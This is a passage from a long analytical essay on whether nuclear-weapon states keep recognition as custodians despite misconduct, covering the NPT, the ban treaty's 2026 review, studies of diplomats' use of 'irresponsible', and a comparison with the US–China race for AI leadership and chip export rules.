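In April 2017, while the ban treaty was still being negotiated, US delegate John Bravaco told a UN commission that a ban would come "at enormous cost to the NPT political process" without eliminating a single warhead. He also expected it to make consensus harder to reach at NPT conferences, as the Exchange Monitor reported in *U.S.: Nuke Ban Could Undermine NPT*.

The United States, Britain and France issued a joint statement on the day negotiators adopted the ban treaty, saying they did not intend "to sign, ratify or ever become party to it". They argued that the ban disregarded the realities of international security and offered no answer to North Korea's nuclear programme. They also called it incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years.

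The three governments added that they would not accept any claim that the treaty contributed to customary international law. Customary law develops from what states do and regard as binding, and it can bind countries that never signed a treaty. A state that objects consistently while a rule is forming may be able to exempt itself, so the three had a practical reason to record their objection at once.

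In their defence, the three argued that their weapons had prevented war, which would justify keeping them even if the three had behaved badly or been slow to disarm. The argument is serious but hard to test, because many other things also changed in Europe and Asia after 1945. It also offers little to states outside the alliances, which would still suffer from fallout or a collapse in trade if deterrence failed.

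Bravaco predicted that the ban treaty would not eliminate a single warhead, and so far he has been right. He was also right that NPT consensus would be hard to reach, though for reasons other than the ban treaty. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over Ukraine, and the 2026 conference broke down over Iran. The final 2026 draft even mentioned the ban treaty, and the United States said it was prepared to accept that draft. Rauf describes France as the treaty's most aggressive critic at the conference, resisting even a neutral reference to it.

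### The ban treaty's first review

The ban treaty's members held their first review conference at UN headquarters from 30 November to 4 December 2026. South Africa's ambassador, Xolisa Mabhongo, presided, according to *TPNW First Review Conference* (2026) by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the main coalition behind the ban. South Africa was a fitting choice because it is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up.

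Governments came wanting progress on verifying disarmament and helping communities harmed by nuclear use and testing, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026). The ban treaty's members can help victims without the nuclear-armed states, though the work would go faster with money from the countries that carried out the tests. Members can also design a system for checking that a country has destroyed its warheads, but they have no warheads of their own to use it on.

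Speaking to the conference for the Arms Control Association, Libby Flatoff credited the treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use, sharing and testing (*Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit*, 2026). But she said it "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states" to act on disarmament and was not an adequate response to the danger by itself.

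She is right, judging by what the nuclear-armed states have done since 2021. The number of usable warheads has risen, New START has expired, and American and Russian leaders have talked about new tests. Supporters of the ban can answer that five years is a short time to make a weapon unacceptable, and that the treaty was never likely to persuade governments that reject it. They often compare it with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which influenced some countries that never joined. That comparison has become less encouraging since 2025, when five European members gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

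Flatoff asked the ban treaty's members to press the United States, Russia and China to freeze their arsenals, add no warheads to existing missiles and return to serious negotiations. She also wanted the five NPT nuclear-weapon states to hold technical talks on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons as militaries adopt AI. These are all duties of a custodian, so a government that followed her advice would be asking the nuclear states to do that job better while still denying that any state should have it. The two positions are consistent, since somebody has to look after the weapons until they are gone, but they show how limited the government's rejection of custodians is in practice.

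### The case for leaving the NPT

Some scholars think that non-nuclear-weapon states should go further and leave the NPT. Thomas Doyle accused the nuclear-weapon states of subverting or breaching the treaty, and argued that the other members may have moral grounds to leave together. Joelien Pretorius and Tom Sauer argued in *Ditch the NPT* (2021) that non-nuclear-weapon states should leave and rely on the ban treaty instead.

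Leaving the NPT would be legally simple. Under Article X, a state decides for itself whether events justify withdrawal, and need only notify the other parties and the Security Council and explain its reasons. A government could cite the five nuclear-weapon states' renewal of their arsenals, the end of legal limits on US and Russian weapons, or the 2025 bombing of inspected nuclear facilities.

The law on treaty breaches offers another, harder route. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a multilateral treaty commits a material breach, the others can suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. A single party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the standard example, because each country's restraint depends on that of the others. But someone would first have to establish that a nuclear-weapon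 state had materially breached Article VI, and no court has ruled on whether one has.

The moral argument for leaving the treaty is that, if the five recognized nuclear states do not intend to disarm, staying helps preserve a privilege that was meant to end. Leaving would deprive the five of the legal text that acknowledges their arsenals and restore some of the leverage that the non-nuclear states gave up in 1995.

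The most obvious objection to leaving the NPT is that a country would lose its neighbours' promises not to build nuclear weapons. The ban treaty partly meets this objection, because its members all make that promise to one another, without exceptions. But Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Japan, South Korea and Germany have not joined. The first three voted to adopt the treaty in 2017 but have not signed it, and the other three boycotted the negotiations. These six are among the countries whose promises matter most to their neighbours, and the NPT is the only worldwide treaty in which all of them make that promise.

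Iran has the most immediate grievance. Members of its parliament began preparing a bill to leave the NPT after the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025, but Iran was still a party at the conference in May 2026. The right to withdraw is least useful to states that other governments already distrust. If Iran gave notice, the United States and Israel could treat it as confirmation that Iran wanted the bomb and attack again.

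### Why the ban treaty's supporters have stayed

The ban treaty's members see it as a way of carrying out the NPT and have never presented it as a replacement. In its preamble they call the NPT the cornerstone of disarmament and non-proliferation and say that its full implementation has a vital role to play. They regard a ban as one of the "effective measures" that Article VI of the NPT requires all parties to negotiate, and on this reading the nuclear-weapon states are neglecting the NPT.

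They also have practical reasons to stay. Article VI is the only disarmament obligation in a worldwide treaty that binds all five nuclear-weapon states. A country that left could still criticise the five, but it could no longer accuse them of breaking a treaty promise made to it. It would also lose its seat at the conferences where the five have to explain themselves.

Inspections give ban treaty members another reason to stay in the NPT. The ban treaty has no inspectors of its own and requires members to keep the IAEA safeguards they had when it took effect for them. For most members, those safeguards come from agreements that last only as long as the country belongs to the NPT. A member that left the NPT would therefore need a new agreement with the IAEA to avoid breaking the ban treaty. Many suppliers of nuclear technology also insist on comprehensive inspections, so a country could lose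 access to reactors, fuel and medical isotopes if its inspections lapsed.

Leaving the NPT would also help the ban treaty's opponents. Since 2017 the five nuclear-weapon states have said that the ban treaty threatens the NPT. If dozens of the ban treaty's members left the NPT, the five could blame them for the damage instead of defending their own record.

Some governments that support the ban object to how the five interpret the NPT. South Africa, for example, has said that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 did not allow them to possess nuclear weapons permanently. A country can belong to the NPT without accepting the five as rightful custodians if the treaty only records that they had nuclear weapons when it was written and obliges them to disarm, but membership looks much more like acceptance if the treaty gives them a lasting right to those weapons. The sentence distinguishing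 indefinite extension from indefinite possession would have supported the first interpretation, so its removal from the 2026 draft mattered.

The ban's supporters therefore continue to work inside the NPT. South Africa delivered a joint statement for them at the NPT's 2025 preparatory meeting, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* (2025). In May 2026 New Zealand told the NPT conference that it looked forward to the ban treaty's review later that year, and Palestine asked every state at the conference to join the ban.

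## Whether misconduct itself costs a great power recognition

Many of the governments that condemned a custodian were already its adversaries or already opposed any state having nuclear weapons. It is hard to know whether the misconduct changed their minds or only gave them another argument for a view they already held. Two studies of the language diplomats use at NPT meetings come closest to measuring the effect.

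### Counting the word "responsible"

Spilman and colleagues added speeches from the 2022 review conference and the 2023 preparatory meeting to an existing collection of NPT speeches from 2000 to 2019. They looked most closely at the five nuclear-weapon states and eight others, from umbrella states such as Japan to ban treaty members such as Mexico. The long period makes the study useful for seeing how the debate changed, but the search terms they list do not include "irresponsible", so it does not show when governments began to make that accusation.

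Dee studied a single meeting more thoroughly. She observed the preparatory meeting in New York from 28 April to 9 May 2025 and searched the speeches, replies, working papers and national reports for "responsible", "responsibility", "responsibilities" and "irresponsible". She found 330 uses. "Irresponsible" accounted for 34, about one in ten, and all but a handful of those referred to Russia.

Dee found examples of all four uses that Spilman and colleagues had identified:

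- **Accountability** looks back and assigns blame or credit. In 2025 China accused the United States of evading its responsibility for nuclear disarmament.
- **Obligation** looks forward to a duty. The Philippines said that the nuclear-weapon states have a special responsibility to report on their arsenals and doctrines.
- **Identity** concerns what kind of state someone is. France called itself a "responsible nuclear weapon state", and even an "exemplary" one.
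- **Manner** describes how a state does something. Canada said that it exports nuclear technology responsibly.

Only identity bears directly on recognition. A government that calls a custodian's rhetoric irresponsible may still accept its role.

### Who calls whom irresponsible

According to Dee, the United States, Britain and France brought the charge of "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric" into the NPT debate at the 2022 review conference. Britain, for instance, said in its *Statement by the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* that Russia's actions and rhetoric raised questions about its commitment to international law. The three countries repeated the charge in 2023 and 2024. By 2025, in Dee's word, it had "snowballed" among non-nuclear-weapon states, especially NATO members.

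Dee gives no counts for the earlier meetings, so the size of the increase is unknown. More than fifty countries had already deplored Russia's nuclear rhetoric at the end of the 2022 conference, so some of what spread afterwards was vocabulary for an existing criticism.

Her list of those who made the charge in 2025 includes nine governments speaking for themselves: Britain, the United States, Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Slovenia, Spain, Turkey and South Korea. All of them belong to NATO except South Korea, which also relies on American nuclear weapons. About a hundred delegations gave national statements in the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's list of speakers, so the charge came from a small part of the membership. The European Union and the Stockholm Initiative, a disarmament group, also made it in joint statements, and their members include some countries outside American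 alliances, such as Austria and Ireland. But joint statements are compromises, so they reveal less about each member's views than its own speech would.

Other governments used the word "irresponsible" against different targets. Russia complained of the "irresponsible policy" of countries that host foreign nuclear weapons, the United States applied the word to North Korea's rhetoric, and Iran used it for doctrines that allow first use of nuclear weapons. In April 2026 a NATO official, Boris Ruge, counted Russia's firing of its nuclear-capable Oreshnik missile at Ukraine among irresponsible signals, according to Al-Monitor's *NATO criticises Russian and Chinese nuclear stances* (2026).

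A custodian can also attack another's character without using the word or naming the country. That same month, China's arms control chief described "one certain major power" as "obsessed with supremacy" (Sun, 2026, *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*).

### Classifying three statements

Three recent statements show how hard it is to tell censure from a loss of recognition. According to Dee, Finland said in 2025 that Russia's withdrawal of its ratification of the test ban was "not the behaviour of a responsible nuclear power, rather the contrary". The Dutch delegate told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that the three states with the largest arsenals had "a special responsibility" to reduce stockpiles and hold talks (Netherlands, *UNGA 1C80*). Brazil (2026) told the NPT review conference that "indefinite possession of nuclear weapons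 by a few" could not remain the organising principle of international security.

| Speaker | Use of the word | Level of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Manner or identity | Censure of an act, or denial of Russia's role |
| Netherlands | Obligation | None |
| Brazil | None of the four | Censure, or denial of the role itself |

Finland's word "behaviour" suggests that it was criticising one act, but "rather the contrary" could also mean that Russia is an irresponsible power, which would be a judgement on the state. Either way, Finland assumed that a nuclear power can be responsible, so it was not rejecting the role itself.

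The Dutch statement is the easiest to classify, but it oddly implies that China's larger arsenal had earned it a more prominent place among the custodians, even though other governments have called its build-up irresponsible or opaque. In 2022 the European Union, to which the Netherlands belongs, assigned this special responsibility only to the United States and Russia, the two states with the largest arsenals. The Dutch delegate spoke of three states, which brought in China.

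Brazil's sentence is the hardest to interpret. Brazil may have been objecting only to "indefinite" possession, in which case it could accept custody for a limited time on the way to disarmament, or it may have been objecting to possession "by a few", and so to the privilege itself. Elsewhere in the speech, Brazil asked the nuclear-weapon states for regular, comparable reports and said it valued measures to prevent accidental use, which are requests for better custody. But in 2023, according to Spilman and colleagues, Brazilian officials had called responsible possession an oxymoron. The sentence also contains none of the words that either study searched for, so counting those words could miss a rejection of the role while recording many milder complaints.

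### What four explanations predict

There are at least four ways to explain how governments respond to misconduct, and each leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | Whom governments should condemn | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct drives recognition | Any custodian that misbehaves, including an ally | Critics cooperate less, and resume if the conduct improves |
| Alliance decides whose conduct is condemned | Adversaries, for acts that critics excuse in their friends | Critics move closer to their own custodian |
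| Power settles the matter | Whoever it is convenient to condemn | Governments deal with the custodian much as before |
| Custody was never legitimate | All the custodians, before and after any particular act | Critics support rules that bind everyone, and better conduct does not satisfy them |

These explanations can be true of different governments or at different stages. For instance, misconduct may prompt a complaint, while alliances determine which governments are willing to make it.

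### Conduct and alliances

The timing of the charge against Russia supports the view that conduct matters. NATO and Russia had been adversaries since at least 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. Yet the United States, Britain and France did not start accusing Russia of "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric" at NPT meetings until it had invaded Ukraine and threatened those who might interfere. As the threats continued, Britain went from calling the rhetoric irresponsible in 2022 to calling Russia itself an "irresponsible nuclear weapons state" in 2025.

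Alliances better explain who accused whom of irresponsible conduct and what the accusers left out. At the 2025 meeting, the Baltic states described NATO's nuclear sharing as a stabilising factor in European security, while a group of states led by Ukraine condemned Russia's behaviour, including its nuclear deployment in Belarus. Russia criticised the countries that host American weapons even though it had announced that it would station its own in Belarus. Iran urged the nuclear-weapon states to give up first use and praised China's example, but did not apply the same scrutiny to China's growing arsenal.

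But governments also choose their alliances partly in response to how other states behave. Finland was a NATO member when it voiced its criticism in 2025, though it had stayed outside the alliance for more than seventy years and applied to join only after Russia invaded Ukraine. Loyalty to NATO alone therefore does not explain its criticism.

Governments have also condemned a custodian on their own side. When France resumed nuclear testing in the Pacific in 1995, Australia recalled its ambassador from Paris, and most of France's European Union partners supported a UN resolution deploring nuclear tests. France stopped after six of the eight tests it had planned, signed the test ban in 1996 and closed its test site, and the protests faded. Censure rose and fell with France's conduct, as one would expect if conduct drives recognition, but nobody had withdrawn recognition from France as a nuclear-weapon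 state. The Cold War had also just ended, so European governments could quarrel with a nuclear-armed partner more safely than they can now.

### How the accusation divides governments

Dee found that charges of irresponsibility add to polarisation among the NPT's members. She links this partly to the format of the meetings, where delegates read out prepared speeches praising their own record and criticising others', and the accused can respond only in short replies at the end of the day. Delegates have no chance to ask what an accuser means by "irresponsible". In one such reply in 2025, Russia dismissed the allegations as "a blatant campaign to demonise Russia".

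A diplomat whom Dee interviewed in 2024 called nuclear responsibilities "our greatest bugbear" and said the words only deepened division. In a later working paper, *Strengthening dialogue in the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026), Dee singled out claims about "being responsible" as especially likely to encourage blame. She and BASIC recommend that governments discuss what their responsibilities are instead of arguing over who is responsible.

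Dee's finding is plausible, but it does not show how much of the division comes from the language. The war in Ukraine would have split the membership whatever words diplomats used, and angry words may be a symptom of the split. Her advice is also difficult to follow while a custodian is making threats. Britain has promoted the approach and hosted the workshop for which Dee wrote her study, but four months before the workshop it made one of the sharpest identity charges at the meeting she analysed.

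If Dee is right, condemnation by rivals could even protect a misbehaving custodian. A government outside the alliances may discount the charge of "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric" as a Western slogan, although it would have objected to the same threats if condemning them had not become a test of loyalty.

### Waltz and the argument from power

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, gave reasons to doubt that some nuclear powers are more responsible than others. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that the weapons make their owners cautious, because any government can see what a nuclear war would do to it. He expected new nuclear states to be as careful as the old ones, and thought that Western fears about the bomb in poorer countries came partly from imperial attitudes. In 2012 he argued that an Iranian bomb would probably make the Middle East more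 stable.

Waltz wrote about how states behave with nuclear weapons. The idea that recognition is only talk extends his argument, but it follows fairly naturally. If the weapons make a government careful, it does not need anyone to certify it as a custodian. Other governments have to deal with its power whatever they think of its character.

Turkey's behaviour fits this view. It joined the criticism of Russia's irresponsible rhetoric in 2025 while a Russian state company was building its first nuclear power station. A country can therefore condemn a custodian's nuclear conduct and still depend on that custodian for nuclear technology. The contract does not prove that Turkey was indifferent to the threats, because Turkey had agreed to the project in 2010 and cancelling it would have been expensive.

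Jan Ruzicka's observation that almost any state can claim to be responsible also supports the argument from power. Recent statements support his observation. In April 2026 President Putin told the NPT conference that Russia was a "responsible party" to the treaty (News On AIR, *Russian President Vladimir Putin says Russia abides by NPT letter and spirit*, 2026). China called itself a "responsible country" in 2025. Even Brazil, which rejects the idea of responsible possession, called itself a "responsible international actor" in defending its plans for a nuclear-powered submarine.

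Still, power cannot explain every difference in treatment. Pakistan's arsenal is similar in size to India's, but President George W. Bush refused Pakistan the kind of civil nuclear deal he offered India in 2005. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, while India had a much better record of not sharing its technology. Conduct therefore gave Washington a reason to treat the two countries differently. But India also had a much larger economy and was a more useful partner against China, so the case does not isolate the effect of conduct.

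Custodians also act as if recognition has value. Russia blocked the final text of the 2022 review conference to avoid even indirect criticism. A defender of the argument from power could reply that Russia lost almost nothing by doing so. But the nuclear-weapon states also need other governments' help with inspections, as Perkovich and Acton argued, and they cannot get all of it by force.

### Gusterson, Biswas and the objection to custody

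Another group of scholars thinks the custodians had no legitimate authority to lose. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson examined the reasons Western officials and commentators gave for trusting their own countries with nuclear weapons and distrusting others. They said developing countries were too poor to afford them, lacked stable deterrence, could not keep them safe and had unreliable leaders. Gusterson found comparable problems in the United States, including accidents involving nuclear weapons.

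Gusterson concluded that the supposed difference between responsible and irresponsible owners rested on a double standard. His argument rules out defending a nuclear monopoly on the grounds of better character, but it does not by itself lead to disarmament. Governments could remove the double standard by allowing everyone to have the bomb, which is close to Waltz's position, or by banning it for everyone, as supporters of the ban treaty want.

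In *Nuclear Desire* (2014), the political scientist Shampa Biswas argued that the NPT helps maintain an unequal world order, and that constant attention to dangerous newcomers makes existing arsenals seem normal. On this view, condemning one irresponsible nuclear power can strengthen the others' claims to be custodians.

Britain's statements illustrate well what Biswas would expect. The UK Government's 2023 opening statement, *First Preparatory Committee for the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference*, described Britain as a nuclear-weapon state "that takes its responsibilities seriously" and then criticised Russia's irresponsible rhetoric. The UK Government (2025) made the same pairing again. The United States similarly promised responsible behaviour and added that not all nuclear-weapon states had done the same. These comparisons don't make the criticism of Russia wrong, but they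 help the accusers present their own possession of nuclear weapons as the acceptable kind.

Brazil's history fits the idea that misconduct only exposes a flaw that was always there. Spilman and colleagues trace Brazil's objection to a "monopoly of responsibility" back to the NPT negotiations of the 1960s. Brazil's ambassador to the UN likewise told the ban treaty's members that his country had defended complete disarmament since those talks (Danese 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Sérgio França Danese, Permanent Representative of Brazil*). Recent Russian threats or American treaty exits cannot have caused a sixty-year-old position.

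A government that rejects custody itself should also criticise all five custodians together. Kiribati, where Britain and the United States once tested nuclear weapons, came close in May 2025, when it complained that the nuclear-weapon states were upgrading their arsenals in violation of Article VI, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Kiribati Statement to the 11th Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference* (2025). A year later Brazil (2026) objected in one sentence to nuclear rhetoric, the expansion of nuclear sharing and renewed reliance on deterrence, a list that covers conduct by both Russia and NATO.

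Conduct still seems to matter to these critics. Danese said that Brazil joined the NPT in 1998 because of a "renewed global commitment to nuclear disarmament". If so, the custodians' apparent willingness to disarm helped persuade Brazil, which had long opposed their privilege, to accept the treaty. In 2026 Brazil warned that confidence in the treaty's balance of rights and responsibilities "continues to erode", which implies that some confidence had existed.

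Spilman and colleagues also report that rejection of responsible possession is growing, especially among the New Agenda Coalition and the Non-Aligned Movement. Egypt, which belongs to both, complained in 2023 of "misleading claims of responsible possession". If governments objected only to the existence of the role, there would be no obvious reason for their objections to grow. Disappointment over Article VI could explain the growth, though the researchers do not measure it country by country.

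### What a decisive test would need

Researchers could begin by comparing what each government said before and after an act of misconduct. Spilman and colleagues' collection starts in 2000, so researchers could search it again for "irresponsible" and add the later meetings. Counting governments would be better than counting words, because one delegate can repeat a word many times. Researchers would also have to record what each government said about the other four custodians. If criticism of Russia rose after February 2022 while criticism of the others stayed level, that would suggest that Russia's conduct was the cause. If criticism of all five rose, that would suggest that governments were losing patience with the custodians in general.

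Even a careful count would measure only speech. Researchers would also have to track what governments did afterwards, such as cancelling a reactor contract or voting to keep a custodian off a committee, and check that the governments had not already planned those actions.

It would help if the nuclear-weapon states had to answer the same questions in public. British Pugwash (2026) reports that Spilman welcomed unsuccessful proposals for special sessions at review conferences, where these states would explain and defend their national reports. Such sessions would let researchers see whether an ally questions its protector as closely as it questions an adversary.

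The most informative test would compare similar misconduct by custodians on opposite sides. Existing pairs, such as Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station and the American bombing of Iranian nuclear facilities, differ too much in their circumstances to show whether a great power loses recognition because of the misconduct itself.

A new explosive nuclear test by the United States would be easier to interpret, since most of its allies have opposed such tests for decades. If conduct determines recognition, Japan, Germany and Australia would condemn Washington by name and withhold some cooperation it wants. If alliances determine recognition, they would express concern about testing in general, as Belgium did in 2026. If power determines it, they might protest loudly but would continue military and nuclear cooperation unchanged. Governments that consider custody illegitimate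 would also object strongly, but their view of the other four custodians would probably not change.

How governments responded later would matter as much as their first reaction. If the United States then stopped testing and ratified the test ban, governments that had reacted to its conduct should restore any cooperation they had withheld, as France's critics let their protests drop after 1996. Those that object to the role itself should be no readier than before to accept an American arsenal.

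## The race for AI leadership and other states' response

The United States and China lead in AI because their companies build the most capable systems. Both states openly say they want to win or keep first place. But a state can lose recognition as a custodian only if other states have granted it, and they are unlikely to have done that unless the state asked to be trusted.

### Claims to lead and claims to be trusted

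A government that claims to lead in AI is describing its position relative to other countries. If it also claims to be a steward, it is asking those countries to accept that position because it will handle the technology responsibly on their behalf. Most American statements claim only leadership.

In January 2025, in his first week back in office, President Donald Trump signed an executive order making it policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, the White House wrote that the country was in a race for global dominance, and that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards. The plan also provided for federal testing of the most capable models for national security risks, but presented this mainly as protection for the United States. It described the reward for winning the race as a golden age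 for the American people.

Trump came slightly closer to claiming stewardship at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes him as saying of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." It also reports him as adding that the United States would watch the technology closely and try to keep its lead safely and responsibly. He offered other countries no way to check this promise about how America will lead.

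China sounds more like a custodian when it addresses other countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it offered to host. In September 2026 the Chinese authorities released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated classification of risks, the state newspaper Global Times reported (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). On his visit to Washington later that month, President Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

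In 2017 the Chinese government also adopted a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China's calls for sharing serve its interests, because it has trouble buying the best chips and its companies gain foreign users by giving models away. Accepting outside inspection of its laboratories would be a larger risk, and its general appeals for cooperation do not commit it to that.

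Neither the United States nor China claims stewardship of AI as fully as the nuclear-weapon states claim stewardship of nuclear weapons. China says that AI should not be confined to a few countries. The United States wants to sell its AI to as many friendly countries as it can, but argues that China should not have the most advanced chips. Critics have less to quote because no AI leader has said anything as specific as President Obama's Prague speech on disarmament.

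### A role without a treaty

No treaty gives the AI leaders a status like the one that the five nuclear-weapon states have under the NPT.

| | Nuclear weapons under the NPT | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status of the leaders | Fixed by a nuclear explosion before 1967 | None |
| What other states gave up | The right to acquire the weapons | Nothing |
| What the leaders owe in return | Negotiations on disarmament under Article VI | Nothing binding |
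| Whom international inspectors check | The non-nuclear-weapon states | Nobody |
| Who holds the technology | Governments | Mostly private companies |

AI has no bargain like the NPT's, and this weakens other states' complaints. New Zealand could say in 2002 that the United States had broken a promise to all the NPT parties, because the United States had agreed to a written commitment. A government that dislikes the AI race can call it dangerous or unfair, but cannot easily accuse anyone of breaking a promise.

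States that lose faith in the AI leaders also have more freedom to respond than those that lose faith in the nuclear powers. A non-nuclear-weapon state must leave the NPT before it can lawfully build a bomb, but a state can start building its own AI models as soon as it has the money, chips and engineers. President Emmanuel Macron told the Assembly in 2026 that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and that France intended to take part in the race. He wanted to reduce dependence on the AI leaders but did not dispute that they were ahead.

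The closest thing to an exchange was a rule the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. It sorted countries into three tiers, let close allies buy advanced chips freely and capped sales to most others, with larger allowances for those that accepted American security conditions. The European Commission protested because the rule put some EU members in the middle tier. It argued that Europe should be able to buy the chips without limits because it was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May, so it is not known whether countries would have accepted a lasting place in the middle tier.

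### What the excluded would get

Private authors have argued more fully than governments that only a few actors should control the most dangerous AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, devotes one of its three parts to non-proliferation. It proposes keeping AI that could serve as a weapon away from "rogue actors", above all terrorists who might use it to make a virus or attack a power grid.

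Their plan has three parts. Governments would track every high-end AI chip, much as they account for enriched uranium, and stop smugglers from diverting any. Companies would guard their models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, because a thief who copies them has the whole system. Developers would build safeguards into the models and verify customers' identities before giving them access to dangerous capabilities.

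Other countries would benefit from some protection against terrorism, and their ordinary businesses could still buy chips and use AI services. But this part of the plan contains no counterpart to Article VI. The leading states would not have to reduce anything, share control or open their laboratories to the countries that relied on them to be careful.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes deterrence as a check on the leading states. If one state seemed close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and, if necessary, bombing data centres. Russia and China could make such a threat, but most countries, such as Kenya and Uruguay, could not and would have to hope that the great powers restrained one another.

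In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a more generous approach. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI, partly by denying chips to adversaries, and then share the benefits with a widening group of countries that supported its strategy. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. The coalition would still decide who qualified, and a country that supported it to get new medicines could find it hard to object later to how the coalition used its military lead.

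The comparison with uranium also has limits, because anyone with a storage drive can copy a released model. Those denied access to capable AI may also need it for their own defence. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, co-founder of the American company Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that his staff had turned to a Chinese model during a cyberattack because it was less restricted than comparable American tools.

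### Paris, New Delhi and the United Nations

Governments that wanted to accuse the AI leaders of irresponsibility would find the most material in the international efforts that the United States has refused to join. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement calling for AI to be open, inclusive, transparent, safe and trustworthy, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

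The two governments refused to sign for different reasons. Vance objected to excessive regulation, while the British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The statement was voluntary and contained few details, so a country lost little by refusing to sign, and China's signature is hard to treat as proof of greater responsibility.

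American officials took the same position at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, where the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States nevertheless joined China and dozens of other countries in the summit's final declaration, which was also voluntary. It seems to object more to international bodies with a continuing role than to statements of principle.

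A UN vote the same month supports that interpretation. The General Assembly approved the members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American representative said the panel overreached the UN's mandate. Most American allies had abstained in the votes on the ABM Treaty to avoid opposing Washington, but this time no NATO ally voted with the United States. However, the panel only assesses evidence, so countries could have supported it because they wanted its advice, without intending to judge American conduct.

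In September 2026 France brought the risks of the most capable AI to the Security Council. It argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses, which would make AI a matter for the Council. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI.

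Kratsios told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

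The two leaders have been more willing to deal with each other. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet did not define an incident. It also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's English text still called it AI, as quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show.

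Hedley Bull expected responsible great powers to manage their relations in roughly this way, so the channel is evidence in the leaders' favour. But he also expected them to consider other countries' interests, and a bilateral channel gives a third country no right to be told about an incident, even one that affects it.

### The chip rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 an American rule took effect that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Earlier controls had restricted sales of chips to China, but Chinese laboratories could still rent time on chips in other countries. According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times, the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or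 more, if it loses that access entirely.

The rule sets no limit on what American developers may build, so an American company can train a larger model on chips that a Chinese company may no longer rent. The nuclear-weapon states have similarly treated the spread of weapons as more urgent than their own arsenals, although the NPT at least obliges them to negotiate about those arsenals.

Washington can answer that the rule is an ordinary security measure against a rival and that it never promised equal treatment. That is a fair answer to China, but a less satisfactory one to a third country that had no say in the rule and whose data centres now need American permission to serve some customers. If such a country complies because it needs the chips, its compliance would show American power over the supply, but would not be good evidence that it accepts the United States as a custodian.

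### Is racing the responsible choice?

Supporters of the race argue that somebody will build much more powerful AI regardless of what any one country does, and that the first to do so may gain a lasting advantage. If the likely alternative is a rival that is less careful or wants to dominate others, they say, a careful country has a duty to get there first. Vance made a version of this argument to The New York Times in May 2025, when he doubted that China would pause if the United States did.

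*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model that helps to show when the argument works. Two teams race to build AI, and each can go faster by giving up safety, measured as the chance of avoiding disaster. Each team's enmity towards the other ranges from zero, where it does not mind if the other wins safely, to one, where it considers that outcome as bad as a disaster.

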